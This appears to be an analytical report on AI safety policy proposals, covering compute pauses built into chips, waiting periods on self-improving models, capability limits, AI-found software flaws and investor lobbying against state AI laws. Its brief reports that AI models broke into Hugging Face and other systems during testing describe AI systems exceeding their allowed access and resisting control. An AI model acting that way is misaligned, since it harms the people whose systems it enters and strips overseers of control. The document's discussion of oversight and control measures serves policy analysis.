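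Buterin's digital example is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A modern passport contains a digital signature from the government that issued it. With a zero-knowledge proof based on that signature, a person could show a website that she is a citizen who has not registered before, without revealing which citizen she is. The website could then keep out fake accounts without collecting names. This does well on both of Buterin's questions, although it still relies on governments not to issue false passports.

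Buterin has a financial interest too, since many of his digital examples use blockchains and he owns a large amount of Ethereum's currency. But he has paid for some of the defences he recommends. Balvi, a fund set up after an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency in 2021, has supported air filtering, vaccines and rapid tests, and requires the projects to be open source, which limits how much anyone can profit from them.

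His 2023 essay is much weaker on superintelligence itself. In nine small polls, he asked whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it, and a majority chose to wait in all nine. He also doubted that rival AI systems would keep each other in check, because one might get far ahead of the others. He suggested that people gradually merge with AI, starting with better tools and moving on to brain implants. That is a hope about the distant future, and he later admitted that he had offered no specific way to slow dangerous AI beyond "vague appeals".

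### Liability and a pause built into chips

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that clean air and secure software might take decades, while superintelligence might arrive in five years. In January 2025 he therefore named two policies he would support if the risk were high and time were short.

Buterin would start by making users liable for the damage they do with AI, which would encourage them to buy systems that reliably follow instructions. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. His most unusual proposal is to hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory whose machines an AI could hijack would then have a strong reason to secure them. But it seems harsh to hold the victim of a hack liable, and a small laboratory could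 not pay for the damage from a pandemic either. Buterin also concedes that liability would not restrain armies, which he considers the likeliest source of an AI catastrophe.

If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, but not those in consumer laptops, would contain a component that stopped them unless they received weekly signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or none, so governments could not quietly exempt their own armies. Inspectors could check chips at random.

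If the computing power behind leading AI systems grows fourfold each year, a 90% cut in that power would return developers to the level of about 1.7 years earlier (log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7), and a 99% cut to the level of about 3.3 years earlier. They would still have any better methods they had discovered since. Buterin calls both policies temporary stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

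The scheme also fits awkwardly with decentralisation, because all three bodies must sign and any one of them could halt the world's AI. If each had a 2% chance a year of being hacked, captured or too incompetent to sign, the chance of an unintended halt would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 6% a year. A critic quoted by Coinlive called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. He is right, and he has at least described the mechanism clearly enough for people to find its faults.

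### Safety as something society can undersupply

Michael Nielsen, who wrote a well-known book on neural networks, came to the subject through what he describes as a personal crisis, when he began to doubt whether he should work on science at all. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) asks whether people will discover "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. These are similar to the black balls in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen thinks people will probably find some if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

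Unlike Yudkowsky, Nielsen thinks the main danger is how much power the technology gives to anyone, whether or not the AI obeys. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be a disaster in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He warns that people sometimes convince themselves that AI will not rebel and then wrongly conclude that it is safe.

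He also explains why this argument is hard for anyone to win. If people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. If someone made a convincing case, people would probably prevent the disaster. And the most convincing case would be a working recipe, which no responsible person would publish. This is a fair reply to Andreessen's demand for a testable scenario, but it means sceptics have to take part of the argument on trust.

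Nielsen's solution treats safety as something that society may undersupply. Markets provide some of it. AI companies, for example, train their chatbots not to insult people because customers dislike it. But he has pointed out that this kind of safety work also speeds up development by making AI more attractive to buyers. Markets do much less to prevent harm to people who are not customers. Suppose that screening orders for dangerous DNA would cost a supplier $1 million a year and prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which only $100,000 would fall on the supplier. The supplier would lose $900,000 by screening, even though the world as a whole would gain $49 million.

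He wants society to speed up safety along with capability, which he calls "coceleration", and to put special effort into the parts of safety that markets leave out. Protection has to grow at least as fast as danger; otherwise, speeding up both makes matters worse. If dangers double every two years and protection doubles every three, then after six years dangers have grown eightfold and protection fourfold, so the ratio of danger to protection has doubled. If both doubled twice as often, the ratio would quadruple in the same six years.

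Someone has to pay for the protection that markets omit. Governments are the usual answer, but Buterin fears that central planners abuse their power or fund yesterday's priorities, and he has worked on quadratic funding, in which many small donors steer a large common fund. If donors give amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

with the common fund paying whatever the donors did not. A hundred people who give $1 each secure $10,000 for a project, whereas one person who gives $100 secures only $100. The formula rewards broad support, but one person with a hundred fake accounts could claim the same $10,000, so it needs something like the zero-knowledge proof of citizenship. Buterin also concedes that it turns into a popularity contest, in which useful but obscure work gets nothing.

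His newer scheme asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. People who overlook scale in this way would have trouble deciding what a pandemic defence is worth.

### Crawford on safety as a product of progress

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, accepts much of this but objects to treating safety and progress as rivals. *Towards a Philosophy of Safety* (2022) presents safety as part of progress. Fire, famine and infection killed people long before there were machines, and people needed inventions and institutions to protect themselves. Crawford disagrees with the cruder versions of Wildavsky's argument because he thinks safety does not come automatically with wealth, and people have to make it a goal and work for it.

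Crawford's *How Factories Were Made Safe* gives a good example of how this happened. In the early 1900s an injured American factory worker usually had to sue, and often lost because the court blamed him or a fellow worker. From 1911 most states passed laws that made employers pay for nearly all injuries at work, whoever was at fault. Employers took out insurance, insurers charged more for dangerous factories and sent inspectors, and safety engineering became a profession. The laws set how much employers owed for an injury and mostly left them to decide how to prevent injuries.

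This is perhaps the best model for an optimist who dislikes detailed regulation but takes harm seriously. It worked because insurers could calculate a price from thousands of injuries a year, but they have no such record for catastrophes. Crawford also wants people to get better at foreseeing hazards, which in Wildavsky's terms means more anticipation.

### Amodei's race to the top

Buterin, Nielsen and Crawford write about what others should do, but Dario Amodei runs a company that builds the technology he calls dangerous. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He explained that he usually spoke about risks because he thought market forces would bring most of the benefits anyway, while people's actions could greatly change the risks. Nielsen proposed nearly the same division of labour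 two months later.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is mostly about what could go wrong, including AI that escapes control, terrorism and new tyrannies. One safeguard it describes is a classifier, a second AI system that Anthropic runs to block answers that might help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei wrote that classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He worried that competitors could save the money by leaving classifiers out, and concluded that voluntary action could not solve the problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares the slowness of governments to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

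Amodei's case for building AI at all rests on what he calls the "Race to the Top", the idea that rivals will copy a safe practice if Anthropic shows that it is workable. He describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds everyone up.

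Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless companies can make the risks much worse, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make them "very small". If Mowshowitz is right that even the best current practice is far from adequate, pulling everyone up to that level while speeding up the race is a poor exchange. Recruiting shows that companies copy each other's policies, but not that the policies are enough.

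In September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, joint action by democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI development, and coordination with China on safety while keeping chip export controls. Two months later he outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, submit it to outside tests, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

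The most original part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a model with significantly greater capabilities, during which the company could not use that model to make future models more capable. The rule is meant to prevent AI systems from building better successors faster than people can understand them. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimated that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland called the idea promising and wanted the period to be longer.

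### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors.

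The AI Futures Project's model gives a median forecast that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so most of the lost progress is soon made up. The less conspicuous 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later.

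Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks is a large sacrifice for Anthropic but a small delay for the world. Nearly all the benefit must then come from how the company uses the time. If its engineers make the weights much harder to steal, the delay may be well worth it. Amodei announced a minimum length for the delay but no test that the new model must pass before training starts, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay worked.

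Their larger disagreement is about how long safety will take. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

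### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

OpenAI moved in the same direction that autumn. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, which shook Sam Altman. He said afterwards that companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden", Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" and expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026).

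On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far AI exceeds human ability. The limits could change over time, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's stated aim had been to build superintelligence, but Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

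Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He has a point, since a limit that companies can move whenever they feel confident does not restrain them much. But a limit that loosens as safeguards improve could still restrain them if someone else decided when to loosen it, so OpenAI's proposal would need an independent judge of the safeguards.

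It also needs a measure of ability. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each word in a test passage, the model gives a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. The loss *L* is the average of −ln *p*, and

perplexity = e^*L*

Under the proposal, companies would agree on a series of perplexity scores, and no company would train a model past the next score until the company had reached a certain level of skill in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. A better model might have a lower score, such as 6.

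Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, something AI companies rarely do, and offered to work on common measures. He agreed that loss is useful for research and for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable and companies could easily game it. He also thought a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which loss does not cover.

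If two companies stopped pretraining at the same loss and one then did ten times as much reinforcement learning, their models would have the same score, even though that company's model might be far better at breaking into computers. A limit based on this score could also lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be a worse problem than leaving it out of the score. Reinforcement learning favours the kind of persistence that models showed in the break-ins of 2026, so more of it could make AI harder to control.

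### Resilience, a view between the camps

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive at the pace that people and organisations change. They neither expect superintelligence to remake society nor defend the status quo. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where someone can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones.

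They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. "Resilience" is Wildavsky's word, but they want more from institutions than he did. Kapoor and Narayanan had explained part of the reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), using the example of email fraud. When somebody asks a model for a polite message about an unpaid invoice, the request doesn't show whether the sender is a crook. The email provider and the bank have much more information, so they are better placed to stop the fraud. Such defences also work when the model has no safeguards.

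The view is persuasive for fraud and for most other harm that people can recover from. For catastrophes, it depends on slow organisations holding back the danger as well as the benefits. That may not happen, because attackers don't have to persuade a hospital or a ministry to change how it works.

### The first test: cybersecurity in 2026

Computer security is the first field in which people can see whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. It should favour defenders, because software companies can test a program before releasing it and send a fix to millions of customers overnight.

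There is good evidence that AI can find and repair software flaws. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the competitors' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release and first gave it to firms that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Early access gave the firms a head start on attackers, which is what Buterin means by speeding up defence.

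The clearest success came in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had examined HAWK for two years before the model found the attack, which took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

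Halving a key's strength in bits cuts the work of breaking it by far more than half. A scheme with 128-bit strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, or around 10¹⁹ years at a trillion steps a second. At the same speed, a scheme with 64-bit strength would take about seven months. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com, and nobody was harmed because nobody was using it yet. If banks and governments had already adopted HAWK, a criminal with $100,000 and a similar model could have made the same discovery and kept it secret.

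Repairing software that people already use has gone less smoothly. When Anthropic announced its April programme, the software's maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. AI can search code day and night, but somebody still has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. If AI finds 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers repair 300, 4,200 known flaws remain unrepaired after six months. This is the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe. AI can practise attacks quickly because each one either works or fails, whereas repairs depend on organisations.

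Hasty repairs can also do damage. In November 2026 outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused them or that they were connected. But it reported that organisations were racing to repair flaws found by AI, that rushed repairs can cause failures, and that the director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the agency's outage. A worse case came in July 2024, before AI played much part, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

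Defenders may still win in the long run, because old software contains a limited number of flaws and companies can use AI to check new programs before release. But the transition is dangerous. If a system has 50 serious flaws and its owner has a 98% chance of repairing each in time, the chance of repairing them all in time is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. So the evidence from 2026 supports speeding up defence, but it also supports Altman's point that society needs time to put the defences in place, even in cybersecurity, which is an easier case than biology.

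### Attacks without a defence, and promises without a penalty

Some attacks may beat any defence, and Nielsen calls the instructions for these "dominant" recipes for ruin. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he thinks implausible. He is more worried about machines or organisms that copy themselves and consume their surroundings. If a dominant recipe exists, the only protection is to avoid the research that leads to it. Buterin's filters and Crawford's insurers could not replace a prohibition on that research.

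Defensive research can also produce weapons. Australian scientists trying to control pest mice by making them infertile accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated animals. Nielsen cites the experiment because a similar change might make smallpox deadlier. A tool that finds software flaws for a bank will find them for a thief too, and a repair can show an attacker the flaw that remains on every computer that hasn't installed it. Buterin accepts that some technologies are both defensive and offensive. Things like air filters are the easiest to classify because they are almost useless as weapons, and they are the best candidates for public money.

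The objection to voluntary limits is that companies can change or drop them. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it could show that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would help nobody if competitors kept going. OpenAI has said it expects its operating principles to change, and promises only to be open about when and why. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told *Scientific American* that he did not believe Anthropic's earlier call for a coordinated slowdown was genuine.

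The companies' reasons for dropping limits may be sincere. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than occasional decisions to slow down. Amodei draws the same conclusion when he asks for a law. Anthropic has begun to publish some of the information a regulator would need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

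### The five questions applied

The proposals for a pause built into chips and for a waiting period come closest to covering all five questions for a specified safeguard, but neither is in force. The training delay is in force, but it binds only one company for a few weeks. Nielsen and Crawford explain more clearly why safety is scarce than who should supply it. All of these proposals are more specific than Andreessen's 2023 plan for defence.

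| Proposal | What hazard? | What measure? | Who must act? | When? | How can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air (d/acc, 2023) | Airborne pandemics | Filters, ventilation, ultraviolet lamps and air tests | Nobody in particular, though charities fund some of it | Before any outbreak | Test the air |
| Pause built into chips (d/acc, 2025) | AI near superintelligence that starts to risk catastrophe | Cut computing power by 90–99% for one to two years | Chip makers and three international bodies | After warning signs, not yet defined | Inspect chips at random |
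| Safety that keeps up with capability (Nielsen, 2024) | Recipes for ruin | Supply the safety that markets leave out | Society in general | Continuously | Not specified |
| Safety as a part of progress (Crawford) | Technological and natural hazards | Inventions, and laws that make harm expensive | Inventors, companies and lawmakers | As hazards appear, or earlier if foreseen | Accident records, where there are any |
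| Waiting period (Amodei, 2026) | AI that improves its successors without human control | No use of a new model to make later ones more capable | Every frontier AI company, under a government agency | For 60–90 days after a significantly better model | Evaluators inside the companies |
| Training delay (Anthropic, 2026) | Theft of the model and poor alignment | Postpone pretraining and improve both | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January | Outsiders can check the dates, but there is no stated test of success |
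| Agreed limits (OpenAI, 2026) | AI beyond human control | No passing a limit without proven safeguards | Each frontier AI company | At levels of perplexity and other measures still to be agreed | Published scores, which companies could game |
| Resilience (Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) | Harm from AI in general | Stronger institutions and defences outside the AI | Governments and other institutions | Before and after harm occurs | Depends on the defence |
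| Plan for defence (Andreessen, 2023) | Bad people using AI | Use AI to strengthen society's defences | Governments and companies in general | Not specified | Not specified |

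## How techno-optimist investors have acted on AI law since 2024

Several of these proposals would need a law. Since 2024 legislators have written bills against some of the same hazards, and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has fought the best-known ones. These fights are useful evidence because acting against one's stated principles is one of the better signs of rationalisation. If investors oppose a bill because of a particular clause, their opposition should weaken when legislators remove that clause.

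### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 to prevent AI disasters. The final version covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. No known model had used that much computing by then.

SB 1047 would have required developers of such models to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents within 72 hours and keep the ability to shut the model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that killed many people or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

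Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener on 2 August that the cost threshold would soon apply to startups, because the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year and many startups had already raised over $100 million. But a startup that raises $100 million rarely spends it all on training one model. The firm also confused two computing thresholds. It wrote that at least three existing models exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning (further training) of a model the bill already covered. The three models had used roughly that many calculations for their entire training, well below the threshold of 10²⁶ for new models.

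The firm's complaint about criminal penalties was stronger. Company officers would have had to certify the risks of their models under penalty of perjury. Wiener had already answered part of this complaint in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and the firm conceded that perjury requires wilful conduct. But it predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates nearly useless. It also objected to fines of 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and feared that the law would cover people who modified open models.

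In mid-August legislators removed the perjury clause and a proposed new agency whose discretion Andreessen Horowitz had criticised. They also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a model. The firm still opposed the bill.

Many opponents of SB 1047 had no stake in the companies the firm had invested in. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes to the bill but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". The free-market think tank R Street Institute and seven other groups asked for a veto in *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, partly because some of the bill's requirements went further than the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic had asked for amendments, and decided after the changes that the bill's benefits probably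 outweighed its costs.

Some of the campaign was misleading. Lovely's *Lies and deception* describes how Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, cited false claims by other opponents, and how OpenAI then cited Pelosi's opposition as a reason for a veto.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill would cover too many models, but Newsom's main reason for the veto was that it covered only the largest. He wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that this could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also asked experts to help the state design something better, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

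### The Little Tech Agenda

Andreessen and Horowitz had published "The Little Tech Agenda" in July 2024, a month before the letter. "Little Tech" is their name for startups, which they contrast with large companies that can afford lawyers and lobbyists. They promised to support or oppose politicians of any party according to those politicians' effect on startups. Later in July, both men endorsed Donald Trump for president.

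The agenda's principle is that rules should not protect big companies from small ones, and one can fairly ask whether the firm applied it consistently. In November 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint statement on AI policy with two leaders of Microsoft, one of the world's largest technology companies. They asked governments to regulate only when the benefits exceed the costs, and to concentrate on people who misuse AI. This does not contradict the agenda, since big and small companies can agree, but it shows that the two were not always rivals over AI rules. Transformer noted in *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* that the venture firm also owned a stake in OpenAI.

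In December 2024 Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who had argued most forcefully against SB 1047, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). But the firm's founders soon became more involved in that debate.

### The attempt to stop the states for ten years

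In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most of their laws on AI for ten years. States could still apply ordinary laws to AI, such as those against fraud. Andreessen Horowitz and several large technology companies supported the ban. They argued that a startup could not follow 50 different sets of rules.

That is a reasonable objection to 50 sets of rules, and Congress often overrides, or "pre-empts", state law to create a single standard. But the clause would have removed state safeguards on AI without creating a federal standard to replace them.

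The firm's position also conflicted with its letter on SB 1047, in which it complained that a fixed threshold would be out of date within a year because computing power was growing so quickly. That objection applies even more strongly to a ten-year ban. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth the firm cited, the computing power used to train leading models would rise by a factor of 4.1¹⁰, or about 1.3 million, over the ten years.

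Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times* and proposed a federal law requiring companies to publish their safety policies and test results. Senators tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years and tying it to federal broadband money, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

### What was left in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with Alex Bores as its main sponsor in the lower house. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

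| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force from 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost at least $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
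| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 addressed most of the objections that Andreessen Horowitz had raised in 2024. It left out the perjury penalties, audits and shutdown requirement, and its main duties did not apply to startups. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, acknowledged that the law had some thoughtful provisions for startups. But he objected that California was still regulating how companies develop AI, and said this might squeeze out startups and strengthen the biggest companies.

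The second half of that objection is weak, because a company with $500 million of revenue is too large to be called a startup. The first half rests on a serious principle. The firm wrote in 2024 that regulation normally begins when a product reaches consumers, and that businesses should be free to experiment before then. This works well for most software, but the break-ins of 2026 are strong evidence against applying it to AI, because they happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models. One of the Anthropic models involved was an internal research model that no consumer had ever used, so a law that covered only products on sale would have applied too late.

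A critic could more fairly say that SB 53 is too weak. Each company writes its own plan, so one that promises little can comply easily. The maximum fine of $1 million is also tiny for the largest developers. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so the fine would be about one millionth of either company's value.

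### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then also Trump's adviser, accused Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to a new essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that described AI as a real and mysterious creature and recommended some fear of it. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state rules that was hurting startups.

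Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most of its requirements. He also said that tens of thousands of startups buy Anthropic's models, so Anthropic would lose money if it harmed them. He added that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had supported much of the Trump administration's AI policy.

SB 53's exemption for small companies is a good answer to Sacks's charge, because a company that wanted rules to keep out small rivals would be unlikely to support a law that exempts them. But Anthropic could still gain an advantage over large competitors. It already published safety plans, so SB 53 required little new work from it, while any that did less would have to catch up. Andreessen's theory of Baptists and bootleggers therefore partly applies, even though Sacks was wrong about which companies the law would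 hurt.

### The order of December 2025

Pre-emption failed again in late 2025, when its supporters could not get it into the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws.

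The order also directed Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order mentioned protecting children, copyright and communities, but included no measures against a catastrophe.

Six days later, Andreessen Horowitz published its own plan for a federal law, "A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation". The firm wanted Congress to punish harmful uses of AI, protect children, have government experts test for serious cyber and national security dangers, and require developers to publish basic facts about their models. Under the plan, states could still police harmful uses of AI but could not regulate its development.

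This plan is the closest the firm has come to specifying a safeguard of its own, and it clearly improves on Andreessen's 2023 essay because it names a hazard, a measure and a body to carry it out. Identifying dangerous models is useful, but someone must also act on the findings, and the plan is much vaguer about what must happen if the experts find that a model is dangerous.

### The federal drafts of 2026

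Members of Congress wrote dozens of AI bills, Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Two drafts proposed compromises to settle the dispute.

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first of these, the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). For three years, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. In exchange, large developers would have to deal with "catastrophic" risks and disclose them, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework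 that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

Few supporters of regulation liked the draft. One safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also objected. But on catastrophic risk, the draft was stronger than SB 53 in one important way, because outsiders would check the companies' work. The three-year limit was also more sensible than a ten-year one, although training could still use about 69 times as much computing power by the end if that use grows 4.1-fold a year.

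The second draft went further. In September Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and pre-emption of state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) credited the news to Reuters. A duty of care means a company must take reasonable steps to avoid harming people, and can face legal action if it doesn't. The power to block a release would let the government act when a test goes badly, which the investors' roadmap did not provide for. At the end of November Amodei was still asking for a federal law with a similar power.

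These drafts are the best test so far of the complaint about 50 sets of state rules. An investor who minds only the inconsistency between states should welcome a single federal law with strong safeguards. If an investor opposes federal duties on developers as he opposed California's, inconsistency was not his main reason, though he may have other good ones.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

In August 2025 supporters of lighter rules launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would follow Sacks's position on regulation, support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians who held the industry back. In November 2025 two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded a rival group, Public First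 Action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

The totals below come from the trackers that the technology writer Molly White runs, in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Citation Needed's *Public First*:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A light federal framework that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
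| Main known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the parent non-profit; Anthropic employees, $3.2 million |
| Spent on candidates | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races by 22 October |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised $80.8 million by this count, about three-fifths of it from Andreessen and Horowitz. The network claimed a higher figure of $125 million for the second half of 2025, but NOTUS found $50.3 million in the super PAC's official filing. The $125 million included money raised by affiliated groups, some of them non-profits that need not name their donors. By April 2026 the network claimed more than $140 million, Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape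 as cash piles up* (2026).

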